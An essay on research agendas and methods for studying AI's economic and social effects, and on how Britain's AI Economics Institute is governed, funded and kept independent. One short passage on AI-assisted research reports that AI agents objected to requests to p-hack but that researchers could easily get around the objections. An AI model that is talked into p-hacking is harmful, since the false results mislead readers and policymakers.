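The prospectus of the AI Economics Institute (2026) lists 12 priority questions, all about the economy. Eight call for new evidence, for example on how firms adopt AI, what happens to wages, and whether a few companies take most of the profit. The other four call for models of the future, including AI's effect on public finances. The institute plans to compare regions, income groups and levels of education, but no question covers children's learning, people's health or trust in public bodies. The list also leaves out who should benefit when AI models absorb the know-how of a country's workforce, a question the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) has raised.

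Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 agenda for the economics of transformative AI is broader. It names nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength for political ends), information flows, safety risks, human well-being and the transition itself. Under well-being, it asks whether work should keep its present importance if machines can do nearly all of it. Their 2024 draft also raises the puzzle that retired people often become happier while people who lose their jobs involuntarily become less happy, although neither group works. The methods in that draft are mostly economic models, indicators and simulations, and none involves spending time in a school or a court.

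A task force of the American Political Science Association has covered some of these topics in chapters on democracy, public administration, public opinion and the labour market. Its *Introduction* (2026) identifies problems that many of the chapters share, including the power of a few AI companies, models whose results other researchers cannot reproduce, and the lack of agreed benchmarks.

*Artificial intelligence in the workplace* (Jetha, Crouch and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a ten-year public health review of how AI at work affects safety, health and well-being. The review will also examine whether the effects depend on a worker's age, sex, race or working conditions. It excludes AI that employers use for hiring, so it will not cover applicants rejected by an algorithm.

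Sociologists have the broadest interests and agree least on where to begin. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, reviewed recent work on generative AI and found it fragmented, with neighbouring fields often working in parallel. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, wants social scientists to study everything from mining minerals for AI hardware to how algorithms influence friendships. Law and McCall, in *Artificial Intelligence Policymaking*, want them to examine companies' political power. Nelson does not rank her questions, so a ministry that can fund only a few studies would find it hard to choose among them.

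Economists and sociologists choose different subjects, but both want to know who gains and who loses from AI, and most of them think the answer depends on choices by firms and governments as well as on the technology. Both also need information that AI companies hold. They differ mainly in what they can already measure with the data available for each subject.

| Question | Main data | Main methods | Decision |
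|---|---|---|---|
| How do capabilities become adoption? | AI usage records, business surveys | Staggered adoption studies, randomised access | How soon to expand benefit offices |
| Where do displaced workers go? | Payroll, tax and benefit records | Linked employer and worker records | Which kinds of help to fund, and for how long |
| How does income move between labour and capital? | Company accounts, wages, tax records | Scenario models | Whether to change what the government taxes |
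| How do institutions change? | School and court records, repeated interviews | Household panels, trials, long observation | Rules for AI in schools, numbers of judges, protection for children |

### How capabilities become adoption

The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) wants evidence of what firms do with AI, as well as estimates of how exposed different occupations are to it. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share data on their use of AI, according to a companion paper (AI Economics Institute, 2026). The institute will also take over an existing data partnership with LinkedIn, and it is exploring what data the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics could provide. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights about how people use AI, but their joint statement does not commit them to sharing the underlying records.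 Data volunteered by large companies also reveal little about small businesses, such as a ten-person accountancy firm.

Once researchers know when each firm adopted AI, they can run a staggered adoption study, which compares firms that have adopted it with firms that have not yet. They first check that both groups were hiring at similar rates before adoption, then compare what happened afterward. If the adopters went from 100 junior staff to 92 while the others went from 100 to 97, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of five junior staff.

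This method can give the wrong answer if researchers compare late adopters with early ones. Suppose AI eliminates five junior jobs at a firm in its first year of use and eight more in its second. In the year the late group adopts AI, its firms lose five jobs each while firms in the early group lose eight, so AI appears to have saved three jobs per firm. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted AI, but eventually no such firms are left. They therefore need records that begin before most firms adopt AI.

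Assigning AI by lottery avoids the problem that growing firms may be more likely to adopt it. A company with 200 teams could give a new AI tool to 100 of them at random, then compare output, hours and hiring a year later. Some of the other teams will find their own AI tools. If 80% of the chosen teams and 30% of the others use AI, the lottery has raised AI use by 50 percentage points. A 5% gap in average output then implies that AI raised output by about 10% (5% ÷ 0.5) in the teams that used it because of the lottery.

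Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites proposals for trials like this, as part of a $200 million programme of outside research. It suggests comparing AI systems that workers helped to design with systems that managers introduced on their own. The results could help a ministry decide what kinds of adoption to subsidise. But a trial inside one company cannot show what happens when its competitors adopt AI too, prices fall and customers buy more.

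### Where displaced workers go

Governments already hold most of the information needed to follow displaced workers, but it is in separate files. A study that links employer and worker records has five steps:

1. Officials replace names with codes, so that researchers can follow a person or firm without identifying them.
2. They join payroll records to benefit claims, training records and firms' answers about AI.
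3. Researchers find people who lost jobs at firms that had adopted AI for the same work.
4. They match each one with someone of similar age, occupation and past pay whose job survived.
5. They compare the two groups' earnings, benefits, occupations and places of residence for several years.

A comparison group matters because pay would have changed even without the job losses. If displaced bookkeepers earned £30,000 before losing their jobs and average £24,000 three years later, counting those with no earnings as zero, they appear to have lost £6,000 a year. But if similar bookkeepers who kept their jobs now earn £33,000, the loss is £9,000. A government that set wage insurance or benefits by the smaller figure would provide too little.

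Employers may dismiss their weakest staff first, which would make displacement look more harmful than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying firms that close whole departments. For young people who never get a first job, the records contain no job loss to study, so researchers could compare school leavers from successive years in places where employers adopted AI at different times.

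British payroll records do not include occupation, so the AIEI would need another source for the third and fourth steps. LinkedIn profiles contain job titles, but people choose whether to create and update them, and someone who has stopped looking for office work may do neither.

Linked records can show that a former bookkeeper now drives a delivery van, but not whether she first applied for 50 office jobs or was glad to leave. A ministry choosing between retraining and help with job applications would need interviews as well. Anthropic also wants to test support for displaced workers before many people need it, through a "fire drill" that rapidly expands selected programmes for job seekers in one American state.

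### How income moves between labour and capital

Company accounts and tax records can show how income is divided between wages and profits. They are less useful for predicting how better AI would change that division, so economists use scenario models, in which they choose assumptions about AI, calculate wages and output, then change one assumption at a time to see which ones matter. According to the AI Economics Institute, existing models rely on untested assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, how easily it substitutes for labour, how workers change jobs and how demand responds.

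A small model shows how much substitution matters. Suppose a firm combines senior staff (S) with routine work (Z), which juniors (J) and AI (A) do together. Its output is

Y = √(S × Z), where Z = (½A^ρ + ½J^ρ)^(1/ρ) and ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to juniors, the firm increases its ratio of AI to juniors by about σ%, so a high σ means AI can easily replace juniors. The formula for Z becomes √(A × J) when σ = 1.

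Suppose S, J and A all start at 1, and the amount of AI then quadruples while staff numbers stay the same. Each junior earns what one more junior would add to output, which is ¼ × Z^(½ − ρ).

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Change in output | Change in junior pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +41% | +41% |
| 2 | +50% | 0% |
| 4 | +54% | −19% |
| Perfect substitutes | +58% | −37% |

More AI has two opposing effects on juniors. It raises the firm's output, which makes people who do something different from AI more valuable. It also makes routine work plentiful relative to the seniors who can use it, so each extra piece is worth less. In this model the effects cancel out at σ = 2, though that point would move if seniors mattered more or less to output.

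Output rises by a similar amount in every row, so a finance ministry that looked only at growth could not tell whether junior pay would rise or fall. Seniors' pay rises as fast as output in every case. At σ = 4, juniors' share of the firm's income falls from 25% to 13%, while the share going to AI's owners rises from 25% to 37%. If a minimum wage stopped junior pay from falling, the firm would hire fewer juniors.

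Researchers could estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and junior workers, by giving randomly chosen firms a discount on AI. If the discount made AI 10% cheaper relative to junior workers and the ratio of AI to junior hours rose by 20%, σ would be about 2. But σ may itself rise as AI improves, so last year's estimate could wrongly predict whether wages will rise or fall next year.

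*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a larger model that also produces opposite outcomes. Wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks only people can do, but they collapse if AI can eventually do everything. Governments can't use either model to predict which future is coming, but they can use them to work out which tax systems would still raise enough money in both futures and which measurement would be most worth paying for.

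### How schools, courts and families change

Research on institutions needs a wider mix of methods because many important effects never appear in payroll data. In schools, researchers can randomly assign different kinds of AI help, as in the Turkish mathematics experiment described earlier. They could then link pupils' records to later qualifications and earnings. Anthropic lists long-term pilots of this kind among the work its fund might support. The results would help education ministries decide which AI tools pupils should use and which exams they should take without AI.

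Courts have received much less attention. AI can draft legal claims cheaply, which could help people who cannot afford a lawyer but also fill the courts with weak cases. Researchers could offer AI legal help in randomly chosen districts, then compare the number of claims, waiting times and successful appeals with those in other districts. Experienced judges could also review a sample of decisions, without knowing which district each came from, because case records alone would not show whether justice had improved. The government would have a reason to hire more judges if most of the extra claims had merit, and might change the filing rules if most did not.

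Research on how AI affects families needs long-running household panels, in which interviewers return to the same people year after year. *Understanding Society*, a British panel, has done this since 2009. Researchers would ask everybody about their relationships, health, income and use of AI, preferably starting before AI changed their lives much. They would then compare how each person changed after starting to use AI with how similar people changed over the same years.

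A single survey cannot show whether using AI makes people lonelier. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* used a 2026 survey of employed Americans and found that loneliness was 13% more common for each standard deviation increase in the number of work tasks involving AI, after adjustment for other characteristics. Before adjustment, the difference was only 4% and could have been due to chance. AI may leave people with fewer reasons to talk to colleagues, or people who already work alone may use it more. A study that surveys the same people repeatedly could at least establish which came first.

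Some changes affect a whole community at once. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) asks what happens to people's beliefs and ways of solving problems when much of a population consults the same few models. A trial that gives a chatbot to one person at a time would miss such changes, because that person's friends, teachers and newspapers would not have changed.

Nelson argues for ethnography, in which a researcher spends months with people and earns their trust. She describes work by Marion Fourcade and Henry Farrell, who think AI may weaken customs that support trust, such as recommendation letters. A university could receive as many letters as before while its admissions staff stopped believing them. Researchers would probably have to spend time with the staff to notice this, though studying a few offices would not show how common the change was.

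### Studies of models that no longer exist

If a trial takes six months to recruit participants, a year to run and another year to analyse and publish, its results may describe AI that is up to two and a half years old. Given how fast AI has improved on the Remote Labor Index, a finding that AI cannot do a job may no longer be true by the time it is published.

Estimates of how long a 50-year-old takes to find a new occupation should stay accurate for longer than estimates of how well AI does a task, because that time depends mostly on employers, housing and savings. Researchers can also keep trial results useful for longer by testing several generations of AI at once. If some teams receive last year's model and others the current one, the difference between their results gives a rough idea of what further progress would do.

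Researchers can save the most time by getting permission to use data, choosing comparison groups and publishing their planned analysis before a shock. A practice run of mass retraining would also show whether a college could suddenly teach ten times as many people. But employers would still be hiring during the practice run, so retraining could look more effective than it would be during mass job losses.

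Continuous panels avoid the delay of setting up a new survey and provide the earlier measurements that a rushed study lacks. Anthropic plans a monthly survey of how people think AI is affecting their work. But monthly interviews tire people. If 3% of members dropped out every month, fewer than half would remain after two years, and those who had lost their jobs or moved away might be the hardest to keep.

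Faster publication helps when researchers have something to report. According to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?*, the political science task force released its chapters as preprints because the subject was changing so rapidly. Jetha and colleagues will search for new studies every six to twelve months and update a public dashboard, which speeds up the review but not the studies in it. Anthropic wants researchers to share findings at important stages instead of waiting until the end.

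Checking a trial's results before it ends increases the risk of false alarms. If researchers check five times as data accumulate and announce an effect the first time it passes the usual 5% significance test, they will report an effect in about 14% of trials where none exists. Using a stricter test at each check solves this, but real effects then take longer to confirm.

#### Using AI to do the research

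AI already saves social scientists a lot of time. Roots of Progress' *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes a researcher completing several ambitious projects in two months, each of which would have taken many months a year earlier. AI can match millions of job titles to occupations, check code and repeat an analysis as soon as new data arrive, but it cannot make the events under study happen sooner. If a retraining study needs two years of follow-up and six months of analysis, cutting the analysis to a week reduces the total from 30 months to about 24.

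By making analysis quick and easy, AI also makes it easier to p-hack, which means trying many versions of a test and reporting the one that worked. With 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. Roots of Progress describes tests in which AI agents objected when researchers asked them to p-hack, but the researchers could easily get around the objections. Publishing the planned analysis beforehand is a better safeguard because it works whether a person or an AI runs the tests.

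Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest simulating economies with thousands or millions of AI agents standing in for people, then testing policies on them. Such simulations may be useful for checking benefit rules, but they are much weaker evidence about mass unemployment, because the agents learned from records of a world in which most adults could expect to work. Nelson raises a related worry that researchers running online surveys may no longer know whether a person or an AI is answering. She also objects that companies can change their models without warning, which prevents others from repeating a study. Researchers could avoid this problem by using open models, which they can save and rerun, but those models are some months behind the best.

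### Is economics crowding out other social effects?

Research on AI leans towards economic subjects in some areas. Jetha and colleagues report that most studies of AI at work have measured outcomes for organisations, such as productivity, and very few have examined workers' health. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports limited evidence on social cohesion and a lack of research on AI's long-term effects on relationships. In *People, Power, and AI*, Melamed and Ladd propose a broader framework that gives inequality, accountability, trust and natural resources equal standing.

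This imbalance may reflect better data rather than economics crowding out other subjects. Economists already had monthly employment figures, tax records and standard ways to analyse them. Nobody has an equally accepted measure of how AI has changed trust in the courts, and sociologists are still debating their basic concepts. Even so, convenient data can determine which questions researchers study. An institute with payroll records and LinkedIn profiles will find it easiest to study pay and skills, whether or not those are AI's most important effects.

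There is a reasonable case for studying economic effects first. Losing income can damage health and family life, so preventing economic harm would also prevent some of the other harm. *Balancing Innovation and Control* draws on Anne Case and Angus Deaton's work on "deaths of despair" to make this connection, and treats insecurity and the loss of meaningful work as major influences on health. Finance ministries could also use the results every year when they set budgets.

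The argument is weaker for effects that have little to do with jobs. A child could become dependent on a companion chatbot, or stop learning to write, even in a country with full employment. Economic records are also easier to recover later. In 2031 a researcher could still use old payroll files to find out what young bookkeepers earned in 2026, but could no longer measure how well that year's ten-year-olds wrote without AI, or how often they saw their friends. A government with little money could therefore have its analysts work mostly on jobs and income, while paying now to add a few questions about children, relationships and trust to an existing household panel survey.

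## Does this research need its own institution, and who should run and fund it?

A dedicated institute is worth funding if it can get data that universities cannot and publish results that ministers or AI companies dislike. The UK's AIEI is well placed to answer the Treasury's questions quickly, but it has no power to demand data from companies and no guaranteed right to publish its findings.

### How Britain founded the AIEI

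The idea came from outside government. In January 2025 the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of automation and well-being led by the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides, recommended a unit at the centre of government to coordinate policy on work across departments. IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) describes what followed. IFOW hosted the review, so it has an interest in claiming some of the credit.

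| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Pissarides Review recommends a unit for the future of work |
| January 2026 | Ministers launch the AI and the Future of Work Unit |
| March 2026 | Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announces plans for an AI economics institute |
| June 8, 2026 | The government founds the AIEI, which absorbs the unit |
| July 2026 | The government advertises for a director |
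| August 31, 2026 | John Healey, the new Chancellor, says the AIEI will cooperate with other G7 countries |
| October 24, 2026 | HM Treasury announces £10 million a year for research on AI, jobs and industry |

The unit's job was to monitor AI's economic effects and advise ministers on when they needed new policies (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). Its expert panel included Mike Clancy, head of the trade union Prospect. Two months later, Reeves announced the institute in the Mais Lecture, an annual speech on the economy. techUK's *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais lecture* describes the institute as a partner for the AISI.

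The AIEI belongs jointly to the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its director is supposed to work within the senior teams of both. This means two powerful departments will read the institute's work, but they may want different things from it. By late August, a government press release mentioned a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so one of the parent departments may already have changed.

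The chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. He also co-directs the MIT Stone Center, which researches inequality and work. Johnson told the *South China Morning Post* that AI's likely default effect is to replace many people who do routine tasks, including early-career office workers, but that it was too early to be sure (Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*).

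In July the institute was still mostly a plan. Jobsgopublic's *Director, AI Economics Institute (AIEI)*, the advertisement for the post, offers £105,000 to £162,500 a year and lists the detailed business case, governance arrangements and pay framework among the unfinished work. The director would also help recruit a chief economist. Applications closed on August 3, and the government does not appear to have announced an appointment by early December. The AIEI seems to have published only a founding paper and a prospectus, though the unit it absorbed had published a labour market assessment in January.

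The government modelled the institute on the AISI, but the institute's budget of £23 million over three years is far smaller. The AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Out-Law News, and another £120 million in October 2026.

The AI Economics Institute is "not a policy-setting body", according to its founding prospectus. If its economists found that a hiring subsidy would help school leavers, they could tell ministers but not start one. They also cannot make a company hand over records. The prospectus promises only to explore access to private data, such as data on how people use AI models.

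### What a dedicated body could do better

The best argument for a dedicated institute is access to confidential data, especially the linked tax, benefit and company records that studies of job displacement need. British law already lets accredited university researchers use government data with names and addresses removed, but they generally have to apply for each project. An institute could link the records once and use them for years.

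This advantage is only potential so far, because the AIEI's founding paper does not guarantee it access to any government records. Sharing a parent department with the tax authority would not guarantee access to tax records either, because the law restricts what tax officials may disclose, even to other parts of government.

A standing institute should also report results faster. Suppose a university team needs nine months to win a grant, six months to get permission to use tax records and a year to do the analysis. It would report after 27 months, while an institute that already had the staff and the permission could report after 12. But such an institute takes time to build. The British government founded the AIEI 17 months after the Pissarides Review recommended a much simpler unit.

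Existing bodies can sometimes move quickly too. The Bank of England, the Atlanta Fed and their German and Australian partners surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of businesses used AI (American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). They needed no new institution because each already had economists and a way to reach firms.

People who maintain a dataset for ten years learn where its errors are, and a project funded by a series of temporary grants can easily lose that knowledge. But government employment does not guarantee continuity either, so stable staffing is a weaker argument for a dedicated institution than it first appears. PYMNTS reports that members of the US Congress questioned officials about the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed $325 million cut to the National Institute of Standards and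 Technology. The AIEI has a three-year budget, and its director is expected to serve three years, though neither side is bound to that term.

The institute's closeness to decisions is more valuable. The Treasury knows roughly when it will present each Budget, so economists there can plan their research to be ready before the Chancellor must decide whether to fund more retraining. A professor may produce a better answer, but six months too late to be used. The AI Economics Institute plans to choose its research based on current policy questions and to provide departments across government with dashboards on AI's effects. Since July, the government has had an AI minister who attends Cabinet and a minister for the future of work, so the institute also has obvious people to report to.

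But an institute that takes all its questions from ministers will tend to neglect problems they have not noticed. In early 2022 no minister was asking about AI and junior office jobs, but a researcher would have needed to start collecting data then to have a good baseline. The AIEI could deal with this by reserving part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions its own staff choose.

### Do universities and existing departments suffice?

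The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, funded the £1.8 million Pissarides Review. The AIEI's £23 million would pay for almost 13 such reviews. Separate teams could study different industries and regions, disagree with each other and publish everything. The review's main recommendation led to a government institute, which shows that outsiders can influence ministers without one.

Thirteen separate reviews would still have trouble producing one continuous set of linked records. Universities reward new findings more than maintaining data, and a professor has little reason to spend years cleaning payroll data for others to use. It would be sensible for the institute to build and protect the data, do the urgent analysis, and pay university researchers for slower or more critical studies. The AIEI's plans are broadly similar, as it intends to commission outside research and avoid work that others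 can do equally well.

Departments already employ many economists too. King's College London's *Professor Brian Bell appointed as Chief Economic Advisor to the UK Treasury* (2026) explains that Bell also heads the Government Economic Service, to which many of them belong. These economists could in principle do everything that the AIEI plans to do. But when MPs asked the Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions about job losses from AI, the departments pointed to other organisations or to current benefit claims. This is reasonably good evidence that nobody had made the subject their main job.

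Duplication is a risk because the Bank of England, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the statistics office and the Government Office for Science all study parts of the same problem. Some overlap is useful. If the AIEI and the Bank of England separately estimate how many junior workers AI has displaced and get very different answers, ministers learn that they shouldn't rely on either number. Having five public bodies send similar questionnaires to the same 20 companies is much less useful.

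### Political pressure

The AIEI's founders want AI to spread quickly. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves repeated her aim for the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country before announcing the institute. The UK government's release on the launch, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, lists the AIEI among measures to boost adoption.

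An official who found that fast adoption was destroying beginners' jobs would therefore be giving the Treasury unwelcome news. Nobody has shown that ministers have interfered with the institute's work, though it has done little so far. But even without an order to change a number, a director who hopes to have the budget renewed might choose a safer question or leave an awkward result in an internal memo.

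In its publication policy, the AIEI promises to publish "selected analysis" where it supports open debate, but it does not specify who selects it. Selection can mislead readers even if every study is honest. Suppose AI has reduced junior hiring by 2%, and ten studies each estimate the effect with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If an organisation published only the five most favourable results, their average would be an increase in hiring of about 0.2%.

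Johnson's public reputation offers some protection, because his resignation would be embarrassing. But he has his own views, and researchers who expect AI to replace routine workers can also design studies that tend to confirm what they believe. Publishing the methods in advance would help with both problems.

### Dependence on AI companies

In their joint statement with the government, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft committed to "close collaboration", partly by building on data and analysis they had already published. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June 2026 to speed up the institute's research.

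The statement omits the terms that matter most to a researcher. It has no list of datasets, no delivery dates and no penalty for a company that withdraws, and it does not specify whether a company can see a critical finding before publication or delay its release. If OpenAI stopped sharing usage figures after an unflattering report, the institute could complain but would have to continue without them.

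Missing data can also hide AI's effects. Suppose the AIEI can see how people use three of the four companies' models, but the fourth company's customers are mainly software firms. A sudden fall in junior programming jobs might then look unrelated to AI, because the AIEI can't see the usage that would explain it.

Britain has gone further in its work on biological threats. The AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, will receive £100 million from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in computing power, model credits and technical support (Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*). The companies would therefore supply up to two-thirds of the total, based on their own valuation of their products. This arrangement may be reasonable for a laboratory that looks for dangerous viruses, since its results are unlikely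 to embarrass its sponsors, but it would be a poor model for an institute that studies whether the sponsors' products put people out of work.

#### The £400 billion figure

A government can depend on a company for evidence without taking its money. In the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, later asked what evidence supported the number. On October 26, 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First (Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*).

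Narayan gave the government's own estimate as £55–140 billion in 2030 and called it "hugely uncertain". According to Stan, the central figure is £120 billion, less than a third of the earlier £400 billion. Narayan did not withdraw the earlier figure in the answer.

The two figures may not measure the same thing, and a fair comparison would need both methods. Public First estimated the "value" that AI could create "under the right conditions", while the government estimated gross value added, a standard measure of output. But a reader who saw £400 billion in an official plan would probably not know that the estimate assumed favourable conditions, or that a company selling AI had paid for it.

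The government's own numbers have caused confusion too. In June, Reeves used the same growth range as Narayan, an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and credited it to the OECD. But she said it could mean up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035, whereas Narayan's date was 2030. In an economy of about £2.7 trillion, an extra 1.3% a year adds about £140 billion after four years and £370 billion after ten. Narayan's date therefore fits the growth range much better, unless Reeves was assuming the gains would start slowly.

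An institute with a duty to check official claims about AI could have found both problems quickly. It would need permission to contradict the Chancellor in public, which few civil servants have.

#### Economists who work for AI companies

AI companies now employ some of the economists who know most about the subject. Anton Korinek, who is leading research at Anthropic (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*), also helped organise the "We Must Act Now" statement and was an outside specialist on the UK's *AI Scenarios 2030*. His expertise is a good reason to consult him, but it also means one person can help define the research questions, advise a government and work for a company that government's decisions will affect.

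Knowing that someone has a conflict of interest isn't enough to tell which way their work is biased. Google's economists gave reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring, which might suit a company worried about regulation. Anthropic has published economic scenarios with annual growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, and the fastest has 12% unemployment. That is not comforting, but a forecast that a product will transform the economy also gives investors reason to think the product is valuable.

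Employers can also influence which findings become public. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to the magazine, Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, told colleagues that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy. OpenAI defended the team's research as rigorous.

Medicine has better evidence on how sponsorship affects findings, because researchers can compare hundreds of similar trials. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness. Nobody has done a comparable count for the economics of AI, where there are fewer studies and no agreement on what a favourable result would be.

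Company funding can narrow the questions researchers ask as well as the conclusions they reach. The economist Diane Coyle discusses Anthropic's scenarios in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). She objects that almost all economic studies of AI examine how far it will raise productivity, and few consider what people would want the extra output for. She does not blame sponsorship for this, and independent economists have the same habit, but a company that pays for research has little reason to correct it.

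A government should work with company economists, because they can see data that nobody else has. It can still require them to disclose their pay and shareholdings, bar them from voting on which studies to fund, and ask someone without company ties to replicate the most important results. The same rules should apply to academics. If the AIEI considered a grant to the MIT Stone Center, for instance, Johnson should take no part in the decision.

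### Other ways to organise the research

| Model | Example and published budget | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | AIEI: £23 million over three years | Close to decisions and public records | Ministers can discourage bad news |
| Company funding | Anthropic's research programme: $200 million | Money and usage data | The sponsor gains or loses from the results |
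| University centre | MIT Stone Center | Freedom to publish | Less access to confidential data |
| Philanthropy | Pissarides Review: £1.8 million | Independent of ministers and AI companies | Usually temporary |
| Legislative office | Office of Technology Assessment: about $22 million in 1995 | Serves several parties | One hostile majority can close it |
| International panel | UN scientific panel on AI | Combines evidence from many countries | Slow, and cannot see national tax records |

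Anthropic's programme is several times larger than the AIEI's budget, so the subject will be studied even if a government leaves it to others. But companies would then pay for much of the research and choose many of the questions. A levy on large AI developers could raise money from the same source while giving them less influence over the research. British financial firms already pay fees that fund their regulator, and individual firms cannot cancel their payments because they dislike an investigation.

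In the £400 billion case, an opposition MP had to find the problem and wait for a minister's answer. A legislative office's staff could have checked the source for him. But such an office normally has to ask departments for their data, and the American one lost all its funding when control of Congress changed.

An international panel is better suited to comparing findings from countries that adopt AI at different speeds. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 that can do this. Its comparisons would particularly help governments that cannot afford an institute of their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known body of this kind, usually takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment, which is far too slow for tracking AI's effects on hiring.

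More modestly, the G7 countries could all ask employers the same questions in the same month, as the central banks did. Each country could learn a great deal this way without giving anyone else its tax records. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* says Britain plans to open the AIEI to cooperation with other G7 countries, but only to share information and evidence "where it is in our interest".

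### Design choices

A government that sets up such an institute has to decide how to protect the institute's funding. One option is to give it a fixed share of public spending on AI, like the 3–5% that the Human Genome Project spent on social research. The amount would depend almost entirely on what counts as AI spending. The October 2026 package listed £621 million, so 3–5% would be £19–31 million, and the AIEI's £23 million already falls in that range. If ministers also counted the £1.1 billion hardware plan and the £200 million adoption package from June, the share would be £58–96 million.

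A fixed share would also mean that if an AI slump led ministers to cut subsidies to AI companies, research on displaced workers would shrink just as more people might be losing their jobs. A guaranteed minimum, plus a share of any additional spending, would avoid this.

The right to publish costs almost nothing and probably matters more. Ministers can publish quickly when they want to. On November 30, 2026, the government released a letter from the AISI to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated the previous day (EconoTimes' *GOV.UK Publishes Four-Page AI Security Institute Letter to Burnham* (2026)). An institute needs to be able to publish just as quickly when ministers would rather it didn't. A workable rule would be to publish every completed study within 60 days, removing only personal details, trade secrets and security information, and to list the title of anything withheld.

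Britain has a good model in the OBR. A 2011 law requires it to report on the public finances, gives it discretion over how it does so, and lets it obtain the government information it reasonably needs. The Chancellor also needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. The AIEI has none of these protections. Adding them would make the AIEI somewhat less convenient for ministers, who might share fewer early ideas if its economists could publish criticism of them. But the OBR has kept working closely with the Treasury under the same protections.

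The OBR's access covers public records only, so an AI institute would also need a legal route to company data, though it may not need new powers of its own. A 1947 law already lets the Office for National Statistics make firms answer its surveys, and a 2017 law lets it require other data from companies for official statistics. The AIEI could write the questions and the statistics office could collect the answers. This would protect confidentiality better than giving every new institute its own power to demand records, and firms would face one request instead of several.

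Voluntary agreements would still be useful, because company staff can explain what their data mean. They work better when both sides know a legal demand is possible. Any agreement should specify in advance which records the company will provide and for how long, and should let the company correct factual errors but not veto conclusions.

The last choice is whether the institute should have an end date. A sunset clause forces politicians to consider whether the research is still useful, and it reassures critics who expect every public body to become permanent. But three years is too short, because an institute that spent its first year recruiting and its second linking records would have only one year of results when its funding ended.

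A seven-year term, with an outside review after five years, would outlast any single British parliament and leave time to act on the review's advice. Parliament could let the institute close if AI's effects proved small and renew it otherwise. The law should also name an organisation, most obviously the Office for National Statistics, to take over the institute's linked records and long-running surveys if it closes.
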